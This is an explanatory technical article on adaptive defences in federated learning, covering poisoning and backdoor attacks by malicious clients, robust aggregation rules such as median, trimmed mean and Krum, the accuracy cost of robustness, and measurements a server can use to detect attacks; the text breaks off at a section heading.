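# Adaptive defences that switch aggregation strategy according to threat assessment in federated learning

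## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the rules for combining them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold and do not share. Phones, hospitals or banks (the clients) each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server combines the results. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check whether a client trained honestly, and one corrupted contribution can damage the model for everyone. Researchers have designed robust combining rules to limit this damage, but these rules can lose accuracy and take longer to compute when nobody attacks. With an adaptive defence, the server estimates the threat in each round and chooses its combining rule to match, so that it uses robust rules only when it needs them.

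### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where a word-prediction model can learn from what people type without anyone uploading the text. Training runs in rounds.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long vector of parameters.
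2. Each chosen client k trains the model on its own Dₖ examples, usually making several passes over them.
3. The client sends back its new parameters wₖ, or the change from the old ones. This vector is its update.
4. The server combines the updates into a new global model, and the next round begins.

In the original algorithm, FedAvg or plain averaging, step 4 is a weighted mean:

w = Σₖ (Dₖ / D) · wₖ

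D is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold, so a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. Communication is the bottleneck on phones, and the long local training in step 2 cuts the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient after every step. Averaging also takes the server almost no computation. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr), it was still the only rule that working federated systems used in 2024.

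### What one client can do to an average

Suppose five clients with equal weights train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, whose mean is 1.1. The fifth client, an attacker, sends 100, which raises the mean of all five to 20.88. If the attacker sends a million instead, the mean is 200,000.88, and larger values raise it further without limit.

An attacker who knows the other updates can also aim. To make the average exactly −3, it sends −19.4. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case: if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single attacker can force any result it likes. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may send anything at all, alone or in concert with others.)

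The median hardly changes. It is 1.1 whether the attacker sends 100 or a million, and 1.0 if the attacker sends −100. No value from the fifth client can move it outside the range from 1.0 to 1.1.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Real updates have thousands to billions of coordinates, so the median needs a definition for vectors. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that work on one coordinate at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately, so the resulting vector may not match any client's update. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of the values for each parameter, with β between 0 and ½, then averages the rest. With β = 0.2 in the example, it drops 100 and 0.8 and returns the mean of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which is 1.2.

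The trimmed mean is safe only if β is at least the share of attackers, so whoever sets β has to guess that share, and guessing too high discards information from honest clients. The median doesn't require a guess, but its error bound has an extra term that shrinks as each client holds more data, so the trimmed mean has the better guarantee when clients hold little data. Both results assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. In a test on handwritten digits with 40 machines, two of the machines trained on flipped labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on). The attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9% under the same attack.

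Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole vectors. With n clients, of which the server assumes f to be attackers, each update xᵢ gets a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ

Krum returns the single update with the lowest score and breaks ties in favour of the smallest client number. The score sums distances only to an update's near neighbours, because a sum over all the updates would let two attackers defeat the rule together. One could send a huge vector that drags the centre of the whole set far away, and the other could send that centre and be selected.

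On the five clients, with f = 1, each score uses two neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest updates | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.5 and 1.1 | 9,702.25 + 9,781.21 | 19,483.46 |

Krum returns 1.0. If an attacker sent 1.05, Krum would select it, with a score of 0.005, but that value lies among the honest ones and does no harm. The proof of Krum's guarantee uses the same idea, that the rule may select an attacker's update but only one close to honest updates.

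The guarantee has conditions. The number of clients must be at least 2f + 3, so five is the minimum for one attacker. Honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient g (the direction in which the model's error changes fastest). And their typical distance from g, multiplied by a factor η, must stay below the length of g, where

η = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

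For n = 5 and f = 1, this factor is about 4.2, so the noise in an honest update can be at most 24% of the gradient. The four honest numbers above are already about that noisy. For 50 clients and f = 10, the factor is close to 20 and the limit falls to about 5%, which is hard to meet when training on small batches of data.

Papers use different versions of Krum, so comparing their results requires checking which one each used. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version that leaves out the f furthest vectors rather than f + 1, so each score includes one more neighbour. In the five-client example, this version returns 1.1 instead of 1.0. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

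The rules also differ in how much computation they need. In the table below, n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. The figures for the three robust rules come from *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024).

| Rule | Result if the fifth client sends 100 | Result if it sends −100 | Needs a guess at the number of attackers | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
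| Mean | 20.88 | −19.12 | No | O(nd) |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.0 | No | O(nd) |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2 | 0.97 | Yes | O(dn log n) |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | O(n²(d + log n)) |

The computation needed for the mean grows in proportion to the number of clients, while Krum's grows with the square of that number because it measures the distance between every pair of updates. For 100 clients and a small image model of 1.66 million parameters, Krum computes 4,950 distances, which takes about 8 billion coordinate differences, while the mean takes 166 million additions. The gap can widen further when the servers must not see individual updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) tested a scheme that hides updates by splitting the work among several servers. With 200 clients and a model of only 100,000 parameters, Krum needed over 26 GB of communication, while a simple check on the length of each update needed 0.005 GB.

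### Ruined models and hidden backdoors

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs or keep training from converging. A backdoor attack makes the model fail only on inputs that the attacker chooses, and leaves its accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that one attacker, selected in just one training round, could make the joint model answer every backdoor input as the attacker wished.

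Attackers also differ in their methods. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, explain that an attacker can poison the data, for instance by swapping labels, and then train as usual, or poison the model by tampering with the training or the update directly. Mozaffari and colleagues treat model poisoning as strictly the stronger of the two. They also point out that the assumed share of attackers varies widely between studies, from under 1% of clients in work on hijacked devices in well-guarded systems to more than 10% in work on fake accounts. A server's choice of f or β depends on which of these threats it faces.

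The difference between attacks that wreck the model and attacks that plant a backdoor matters for an adaptive defence, because a server that monitors accuracy will detect only the first kind. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated jet-engine data divided among four operators. When one operator scaled up its update, the global model diverged in every run. When an operator planted a backdoor that hides an approaching engine failure, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time against plain averaging, and accuracy on clean data showed no statistically significant change.

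Krum cut the backdoor's success by an order of magnitude in that study, and it was the only rule tested that withstood two colluding operators out of four. The second result is not reassuring, because Bareilles and colleagues prove that no rule can have a worst-case guarantee unless attackers are fewer than half, and here they were exactly half. Krum's own guarantee also requires at least five clients when f = 1. With four, it scores each update against a single neighbour, so two attackers who sent identical updates would both score zero and Krum would select one of them.

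### Why honest updates look like outliers

The discussion so far has assumed that honest clients send similar updates. But a phone holds its owner's photographs and messages, and a hospital has its own mix of patients. Such heterogeneous data is usually called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Clients with different data compute different updates, and a robust rule has only those updates as input.

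Suppose three of five honest clients send +1 and two send −1 because they hold different kinds of data. The mean is 0.2, which reflects both groups. The median is 1, and Krum with f = 1 also returns 1, since each +1 update has two identical neighbours and therefore a score of zero. Neither result reflects the two clients that sent −1, even though there is no attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses a similar example to explain why robust rules can lose accuracy even when every client is honest.

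They also designed a mimic attack that exploits this weakness. Every attacker copies the update of one honest client, which over-represents that client and leaves the server no abnormal updates to filter out. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and non-IID data, Krum ended at 37% accuracy and the median at 64%, compared with 93% for plain averaging. So a robust rule is not always safer than plain averaging, even when a round is under attack.

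Bareilles and colleagues measure an aggregation rule's error as the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance among those updates. With f attackers among n clients, no rule can bring this ratio below f / (n − 2f) in the worst case. For five clients, that limit is one third with one attacker and 2 with two. Heterogeneous data increase the variance among honest updates, which raises the unavoidable error.

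Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a partial remedy. The server averages the updates in small random groups, then applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another than the individual updates do. But one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, and Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that groups of two can therefore halve the share of attackers needed to break a rule, from 50% to 25%.

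### The three parts of an adaptive defence

A server that adapts its behaviour to the threat needs a threat estimate, a decision rule and a set of aggregation rules to choose from. The server computes the estimate, which is one or a few numbers, from the updates, then uses the decision rule to choose an aggregation rule based on that estimate. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) has a similar structure, with a measuring layer, a learning agent and three aggregation rules.

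In a toy version with the five clients, the threat estimate is the largest distance of any update from the median. The decision rule raises an alarm when that distance is above 1, and the server responds by returning the median instead of the mean. If the fifth client is honest and sends 1.2, the largest distance is 0.4 and the server returns the mean, 1.12. If it sends 100, the distance is 98.9 and the server returns the median, 1.1. The server misses an attacker who sends 2.0, because the distance is only 0.9, and the mean moves to 1.28. An honest client with unusual data who sends 3.0 sets off a false alarm.

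Mozaffari and colleagues also use "adaptive" for rules such as MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, which take the number of attackers as an input. Many other defences keep one rule and change how much each client counts within it. *FedRDF* (Mármol Campos, Gonzalez-Vidal and colleagues, 2024) describes FLTrust as giving each client a trust score based on the direction of its update, setting negative scores to zero, rescaling the updates and averaging them. FLTrust does this in every round, so an honest client with unusual data loses influence even when there is no threat. FedRDF's own method changes the rule. It tests each round for attackers and uses plain averaging if it finds none.

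A switching defence differs from one that reweights clients because it selects the aggregation procedure from a single judgement about the whole round. If it judges the round safe, it can use exactly the plain average, with every client at full weight. The formulas alone do not always distinguish the two designs, since Krum amounts to giving one client a weight of one and the rest zero.

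## Deciding whether switching is worth it

A switching defence can recover only the accuracy lost by using a robust aggregation rule all the time. If that rule loses no accuracy when nobody attacks, the server can leave it on and does not need to estimate the threat. Plain averaging is enough if attackers never appear. Otherwise, the value of switching depends on how much accuracy the robust rule loses, how much an attack damages plain averaging, and how often attacks happen.

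### What protection costs when nobody attacks

Mármol Campos and colleagues measured the penalty and the damage on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, divided among 3,550 clients. They picked 100 clients at random, trained a small image network for 50 rounds under each rule, and averaged five runs. They tested two attacks. In the simpler one, the attackers sent random weights. In the other, called min-max, the attackers pooled their honestly trained updates and all sent the same vector. They chose it to be as far as possible from the pool's average, while keeping its distance from every pooled update within the largest distance between any two of those updates.

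| Attack | Share of attackers | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Fourier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.8697 | 0.8489 | 0.8688 | 0.8169 | 0.8529 |
| Random weights | 5% | 0.8437 | 0.8520 | 0.8554 | 0.8046 | 0.8577 |
| Random weights | 10% | 0.8174 | 0.8526 | 0.8511 | 0.7951 | 0.8553 |
| Random weights | 20% | 0.7239 | 0.8562 | 0.8472 | 0.8019 | 0.8575 |
| Random weights | 50% | 0.4095 | 0.7854 | 0.7761 | 0.8065 | 0.8195 |
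| Min-max | 5% | 0.0569 | 0.8437 | 0.8495 | 0.0504 | 0.8564 |
| Min-max | 20% | 0.0587 | 0.8209 | 0.8234 | 0.0591 | 0.8334 |
| Min-max | 45% | 0.0572 | 0.0558 | 0.7884 | 0.0580 | 0.8083 |

The Fourier rule, which they devised, uses a Fourier transform to find the value around which the clients' values for each parameter cluster most densely.

Without an attack, the median lowers accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and Krum lowers it by 5.3. The trimmed mean appears to lower it by only 0.1, but the researchers set the rule to the true number of attackers in every test, so with no attackers it trimmed nothing and computed an ordinary average. A server without this information has to trim some values in every round, so 0.8688 is not a fair estimate of the rule's accuracy in use.

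The differences between rules are also close in size to the noise. The median scored 0.8562 when 20% of clients sent random weights and 0.8489 when nobody attacked, although such an attack should not improve a model. In a longer, 90-round test, the researchers reported two no-attack results for the Fourier rule, 0.8768 and 0.8691. So even averages over five runs vary by about a point, and the measured loss from using the median is only about twice that.

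Longer training also narrowed the gap. After 90 rounds, the median was 1.0 to 1.4 points behind the trimmed mean with nothing trimmed, which can stand in for plain averaging. Part of the 2.1-point gap at 50 rounds therefore came from slower learning, which a server can make up for with more rounds if it has time.

### The break-even share of attacks

Let c be the accuracy that a robust rule loses when nobody attacks, b the accuracy that it saves under attack, and p the share of training runs that attackers target. Always using the robust rule beats always averaging when p·b is greater than (1 − p)·c, which means when p is above

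p* = c / (c + b)

For the median, c is 0.8697 − 0.8489 = 0.0208. When 20% of clients send random weights, b is 0.8562 − 0.7239 = 0.1323. This makes p* 0.0208 / 0.1531, or about 14%. If only 5% of clients attack, b falls to 0.0083 and p* rises to about 71%.

A perfect switch, a hypothetical server that always detects correctly whether attackers are present, beats constant averaging by p·b and the constant median by (1 − p)·c. Its advantage over the better of the two is largest at p*, where that advantage equals c·b / (c + b).

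| Attack on the 100 clients | Accuracy the median saves (b) | Break-even share of runs (p*) | Largest possible lead of a perfect switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 5% of clients | 0.8 points | 71% | 0.6 points |
| Random weights, 10% of clients | 3.5 points | 37% | 1.3 points |
| Random weights, 20% of clients | 13.2 points | 14% | 1.8 points |
| Min-max, 5% of clients | 78.7 points | 2.6% | 2.0 points |

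The last column is small in every row because the lead can never exceed c. On these data, even a switch with perfect information gains at most two points over the better constant rule. A real switch also makes mistakes, losing b points for each missed attack and c for each false alarm. When 20% of clients send random weights, missing the attack in one run cancels the gain from about six runs in which the server correctly chose averaging. For the min-max attack, it cancels the gain from 38 such runs.

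Krum does much worse than the median as a constant rule. When 20% of clients send random weights, it breaks even with plain averaging at an attack frequency of about 40%. With 5% attackers, it scores below plain averaging under both the random-weights and min-max attacks, so it isn't worth using at any attack frequency. It fails under min-max because it favours identical updates, and the attackers all send the same one.

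These break-even figures are rough. If the median actually lost one point of accuracy when there was no attack, p* for the 20% attack would be 7%, and at three points it would be 18%. The 71% figure is much less certain, because the 0.8-point benefit used to calculate it is within the noise. One more point of benefit would lower it to 53%, and with one point less the median would never be worth using. The min-max result also needs replication. That attack keeps the attackers' vector close to honest updates, so five such vectors among 100 can shift one round's average by only about a twentieth of the spread between clients. A drop from 87% to under 6% is surprising, even if the shift repeats in every round.

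The attackers in these tests acted in every round of an attacked run, so p is measured in whole runs. A server that switches round by round may face intermittent attacks, which could do a different amount of damage. The calculation also leaves out computing time, which has its own break-even point.

### Why robust rules lose accuracy without attackers

The small loss of accuracy on FEMNIST does not carry over to every system. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that, when there are no attackers, a robust rule's worst-case error grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate.

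A short example shows why. Suppose a rule tolerates f attackers among n clients. By the usual definition of robustness, its result must stay close to the average of any group of n − f clients, since that group might be the honest one, and the allowed distance shrinks to zero as the group's members come to agree. Now let n − f clients send 0 and the other f, who are also honest, send 1. The larger group agrees perfectly, so the rule must return 0. The true average is f/n. Dividing the squared error, f²/n², by the variance of the updates, f(n − f)/n², gives

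f / (n − f)

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) proved in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that no rule that tolerates f attackers can guarantee a ratio smaller than f / (n − a − f), where a is the number of attackers present. When a = f, this is the limit f / (n − 2f) in the work of Bareilles and colleagues.

With 100 clients, the minimum worst-case ratio of squared error to variance is 0.05 for a rule that tolerates five attackers, 0.25 for 20 and 0.67 for 40. The trimmed mean achieves these minimums exactly. The median has no setting for the number of attackers, so its worst-case ratio is always 49/51, or 0.96, which is the minimum for a rule that tolerates 49 attackers. For the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, the ratio is 1. The earlier example of five honest clients, three sending +1 and two sending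 −1, is a worst case for the median. The squared error is 0.64 and the variance 0.96, a ratio of two thirds, which equals f / (n − f) for n = 5 and f = 2.

An error in every round could still cancel out over a long training run. Yang and colleagues proved that in the worst case it does not. Their analysis covers gradient descent in which clients take one step per round, and Chen and colleagues extended it to clients that take several. The proofs by Chen and colleagues assume that the loss has a finite minimum, that each client's gradient changes smoothly, and that the gradients of honest clients differ from their average by at most G² in mean square. G² therefore measures how heterogeneous the data are. When nobody attacks, there are problems on which the squared gradient stays, on average, at or above

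f·G² / (n − f)

however long training lasts, unless the model never moves from its starting point. The loss itself stays above its minimum by at least f·G² / (2μ(n − f)), even on well-behaved problems that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under that condition, a high loss always comes with a steep gradient, and μ measures how steep.

The proof uses a problem similar to the example with zeros and ones. The best value of a single parameter is −1 for f clients and 0 for the rest. The robust rule moves the model toward 0, the majority's best value, but the best value for all n clients together is −f/n, so more rounds bring the model closer to the wrong value.

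If all clients have the same data, G² is zero and the floor disappears. The loss depends on the product of heterogeneity and the number of attackers tolerated, so doubling that number adds more loss when clients differ more. However, the theory cannot predict the loss in accuracy points, because it describes the worst arrangement of clients and the "tight" bounds in this work agree only up to a constant. For the trimmed mean with no attackers, the upper bound on the squared gradient is 90 times the lower bound.

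Chen and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, divided among 16 clients. The server used a trimmed mean, and there were no attackers.

| Values trimmed at each end | Very different client data | Moderately different | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain averaging) | 65.61% | 78.76% | 80.24% |
| 1 | 62.28% | 77.31% | 79.45% |
| 2 | 53.01% | 77.13% | 79.63% |
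| 4 | 48.47% | 76.80% | 77.93% |
| 7 | 43.38% | 75.01% | 77.87% |

Trimming four values at each end caused a loss of 17.1 points when the clients' data were very different and 2.3 when they were similar. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its exact shape. With very different data, going from two trimmed values to seven multiplies f / (n − f) by more than five but does not quite double the measured loss.

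The researchers then let four of the 16 clients send random noise. Plain averaging fell to about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the trimmed mean with four values trimmed scored 54.58% on very different data and 75.80% on similar data. The break-even is therefore at about 28% of runs under attack for very different data and 3% for similar data. A perfect switch could lead by at most 12.4 points in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Switching can therefore help most when clients' data differ widely, since a constant trimmed mean does almost as well when the data are similar.

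### How often real systems are attacked

The frequency p is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. Nobody seems to have published a count of attacks on working federated systems, and operators have little reason to. Researchers instead estimate how many clients an attacker could control.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most of the literature assumes attackers control far too many clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients, a common assumption, would control 250 million phones. They took 0.1% as a practical share for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who tamper with updates directly. Larger shares are realistic in less protected systems. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, an attacker on such a system can imitate many phones on one computer with free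 emulator software, or rent hijacked cameras and routers from a botnet.

The kind of system also affects how many rounds include an attacker. If a server draws 100 clients at random from a large population, about 1% of rounds contain at least one attacker when 0.01% of the population are attackers, about 10% when 0.1% are, and nearly all when 5% are. Most rounds in a very large and well-guarded system are therefore clean, even during an attack. In a system open to fake accounts, an attack affects almost every round, so a switching defence would keep using the robust rule until the attack ended.

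When Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote, Gboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank all used plain averaging. Mozaffari and colleagues still found no other rule in use in 2024, and González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, call averaging the standard approach. So most operators face the practical choice of whether to add any protection at all, and the research gives them limited help. In a 2026 review, Raj P V and colleagues found that studies use such different data, attacks and measures that it is hard to verify how far a result applies in practice.

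Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust at realistic shares of attackers. Their results support this for data poisoning but less well for tampering with updates. On FEMNIST, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered the accuracy of averaging from 83.4% to 81.4%, while tampering by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. On Purchase, another benchmark, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3% under the same data poisoning and to 76.4% under the same tampering. Losing nine or ten points of accuracy when one client in 10,000 tampers with its updates is a reason to use some protection.

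Tampering has been considered unlikely in federations of up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. This is a reason to expect a lower p, but it does not reduce b. In the jet-engine study by Mitra and colleagues, one operator out of four could wreck the shared model in every run.

### The case for one cheap rule, always on

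If a robust rule did not reduce accuracy, the break-even share would be zero and switching would gain nothing. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that norm-bounding comes close to this. The server sets a maximum length τ, shrinks any longer update to that length, and takes the average. With the five clients from the introduction and τ = 2, the attacker's update of 100 shrinks to 2, and the average is 1.28 instead of 20.88. If every update is shorter than τ, the result is the plain average.

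In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and heterogeneous data, norm-bounding matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging, while MultiKrum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum lost about 40 points here but five on FEMNIST, so an operator cannot infer how much accuracy a rule will lose from someone else's experiment. Norm-bounding also takes about as little computation as averaging. In the same study, when 1% of clients were attackers, ten to a hundred times the practical shares, attacks lowered the accuracy of the robust rules tested by less than one point in most settings. Even limiting how many examples each client may contribute was an effective defence against poisoned data.

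Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues also favour simple methods in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025). Their server adds synthetic updates to the clients' updates and then applies an ordinary median or trimmed mean, which they present as sufficient protection.

The case against switching is strong for a large system with well-guarded clients. When c is near zero, a switch gains almost no accuracy and adds a detector that can fail and that attackers can learn to exploit. But the evidence comes from attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, where the attacker controls at most a few percent of clients. It does not cover backdoors, and results in other settings are worse. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that shortening updates to a fixed length before applying a robust rule helps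 against some attacks but is useless or even harmful against others. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* found that two older attacks, once adjusted to the natural spread of heterogeneous updates, often did more damage than min-max and could severely weaken existing defences. These weaknesses also affect a switch, because it uses the same rules once it raises the alarm.

Switching to a robust rule can also make the model worse even when the server has correctly detected an attack. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that plain averaging is more robust than the leading robust rules when attackers only corrupt the labels of their training data and the clients' data are sufficiently heterogeneous, so b is negative in that situation.

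An operator can estimate c before building a detector by training on simulated clients, without attackers, both with and without the robust rule. If the difference is within the noise, a constant rule is the better choice. A large difference is probably due to heterogeneous data, which also make an attack harder to recognise. *On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar conflict among participants who judge one another's updates. Those with the most to learn from the others remain open to manipulation, because anyone who knows enough to reject bad updates accurately has little left to learn.

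## Choosing what to measure as a sign of attack

A server that switches aggregation rules must estimate the threat using only the clients' updates, its record of earlier rounds, and perhaps a small data set of its own. Every measurement researchers have built from these misses some attacks and can give false alarms when clients are honest.

### Length and direction

The cheapest measurement is the length, or L2 norm, of each update:

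‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

A length test catches an attacker who multiplies its update by a large factor to outweigh the honest clients. Alhelou, Singh and Wang, in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, use one to protect intrusion detectors on industrial devices. The test processes each update once, so its running time grows as O(nd), like that of averaging. Haque and colleagues compute the variance of the lengths in each round, which rises when one update is much longer than the others. They also built a "stealth" attack that evades this measurement by giving the attacker's update the average length of the honest ones.

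An attacker can also reverse the sign of its honest update, which pushes the model away from what it should learn. Squaring removes the sign, so the length stays the same. The cosine similarity of two updates measures direction instead:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose three honest clients send (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), each of length 5. Then an attacker takes over the first client and sends (−3, −4).

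| Measurement | All honest | First update reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the lengths | 0 | 0 |
| Average cosine between pairs | 0.79 | −0.25 |
| Length of the mean update | 4.63 | 2.03 |

The length of the mean update, which Haque and colleagues also use, falls when updates oppose each other, because they cancel. The server can compute the average cosine between pairs of updates in O(nd) operations, whereas computing the cosine of every pair takes O(n²d). It scales each of the n updates to length 1, adds them to get a vector s, and computes (‖s‖² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

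Alhelou and colleagues write that sign-flipping leaves a characteristic pattern in the lengths of the vectors that clients send. That can be true only if clients send their full parameters rather than the change. If the old model is w and the honest change is x, the attacker sends w − x instead of w + x, and these can differ in length. But the length mostly reflects the old model, which all clients share. In Alhelou and colleagues' trial with five clients, one attacker multiplied its update by ten and another flipped signs. The test flagged two clients in one round but only one in each of the next two rounds.

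Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, since multiplying an update by 100 doesn't change its direction. Even together, the two measurements miss the mimic attack, in which attackers copy an honest client. Cosine similarity can also miss backdoors. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, grouped 20 clients by the cosine distances between their updates while nine of them planted a backdoor. The grouping rejected every honest client and missed 81% of the attackers.

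The server can instead compare each update with a reference. FLTrust trains a reference update x₀ on a small clean data set and gives each client update xᵢ a trust score of max(0, cos(xᵢ, x₀)), as *PRoVeFL* describes. Attackers cannot influence x₀ directly, however many there are. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that collecting clean data on the server contradicts the privacy purpose of federated learning and is hard in practice. A reference computed from the clients' own updates avoids this problem, but attackers can influence it. Unless the server first scales all updates to the same length, one very large update can dominate their sum and so have a cosine similarity of almost 1 with it.

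Hu and colleagues measure disagreement across the round as the variance of the cosine distances from the updates to their centre c:

D = Var(1 − cos(xᵢ, c))

They interpret a small D as a sign of a stealthy backdoor, and a large D as a sign of either an aggressive attack or heterogeneous data. However, D is also small in a clean round when clients hold similar data. D can help tune a filter that is always on, but it cannot show whether a round is under attack.

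### Distribution tests across clients

Attackers who each deviate only moderately may still make the clients' values lopsided as a group. MESAS, the defence that Krauß and Dmitrienko designed, tests for this. For each client, it computes the distance and the cosine distance from the old model, the number of parameters that increased, the variance of the parameters, and the largest and smallest non-zero changes. It then processes each of these measurements in turn:

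1. It finds the median of the clients' values.
2. It splits the values into those above and those below the median, and replaces each with its distance from the median.
3. It tests whether the two lists could come from the same distribution. A t-test compares their averages, Levene's test compares their spreads, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions.
4. It also marks any original value more than three standard deviations from the mean.

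The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) and G(x) are the fractions of the first and second lists at or below x. If the distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on one side and 0.2, 3.9 and 4.1 on the other, the gap between F and G is largest at 0.5, where F is 1 and G is one third, so D is 0.67. Lists this short provide only weak evidence, because with seven clients each list has three values, and two such lists have no overlap one time in ten by chance.

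The comparison also relies on a majority of clients being honest, so that the median reflects honest updates. Attackers can keep the two sides balanced by placing equal numbers of values above and below the median. Using six measurements makes this harder, because adjusting an update to pass one test tends to change another measurement. In a test where nine of 20 clients poisoned 30% of their data, MESAS cut the backdoor's success rate from 62% to 2%. It added 24 seconds per round on average.

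### Scores from a trained detector

A server can also learn what normal updates look like and score new ones by how unusual they are. An isolation forest does this with many trees that split the data at random. A point far from the others usually ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical point takes many. The standard score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c(m))

where h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c(m) is the number expected for a tree built on m points. A typical point scores about 0.5, and one that a few splits isolate scores closer to 1.

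*SecureFed-AI* (Khudier, Abbas and Abdulhadi, 2026) summarises each update in 11 statistics, including its mean, standard deviation, length and sparsity, and scores it with 100 trees. It reports detecting 94% to 99% of attacks, depending on the type. For a language model of 110 million parameters, extracting the statistics and scoring them took 165 milliseconds, compared with 2,850 for the plain-averaging baseline.

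The detector learns from the first three rounds, so these must be free of attackers. With four clients, it has only 12 updates from which to learn the normal range of 11 statistics. It also cannot detect anything that the statistics don't capture. Reversing an update's sign changes its mean but not its standard deviation, length or sparsity. *GShield* (2025) also learns a baseline of honest updates, and needs no clean data on the server.

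### Accuracy on data held by the server

The server can test the global model after each round and compute the change in accuracy, Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁. Haque and colleagues measure this change on a small validation set and use it as part of the feedback for their learning agent. The change measures harm directly, whatever the updates look like, but the server can compute it only after combining the updates. To prevent the damage, the server has to keep the old model or test a trial average first.

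Small test sets also make the measurement noisy. If 25 of 500 answers change at random between rounds, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, accuracy typically moves by about five answers, or one percentage point. A slow attack that lowers accuracy by half a point per round would be hard to distinguish from this noise.

Clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor, however large the test set, because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger that activates it. In the experiment by Krauß and Dmitrienko, the average of the honest clients' models scored 63.57% on clean images and gave the attacker's answer on 1.85% of triggered ones. When the nine poisoned models were added, clean accuracy rose slightly to 63.85%, while the average gave the attacker's answer on 61.96% of triggered images. To detect the backdoor by testing triggered inputs, the server would have to know the trigger.

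### A client's consistency with its own past

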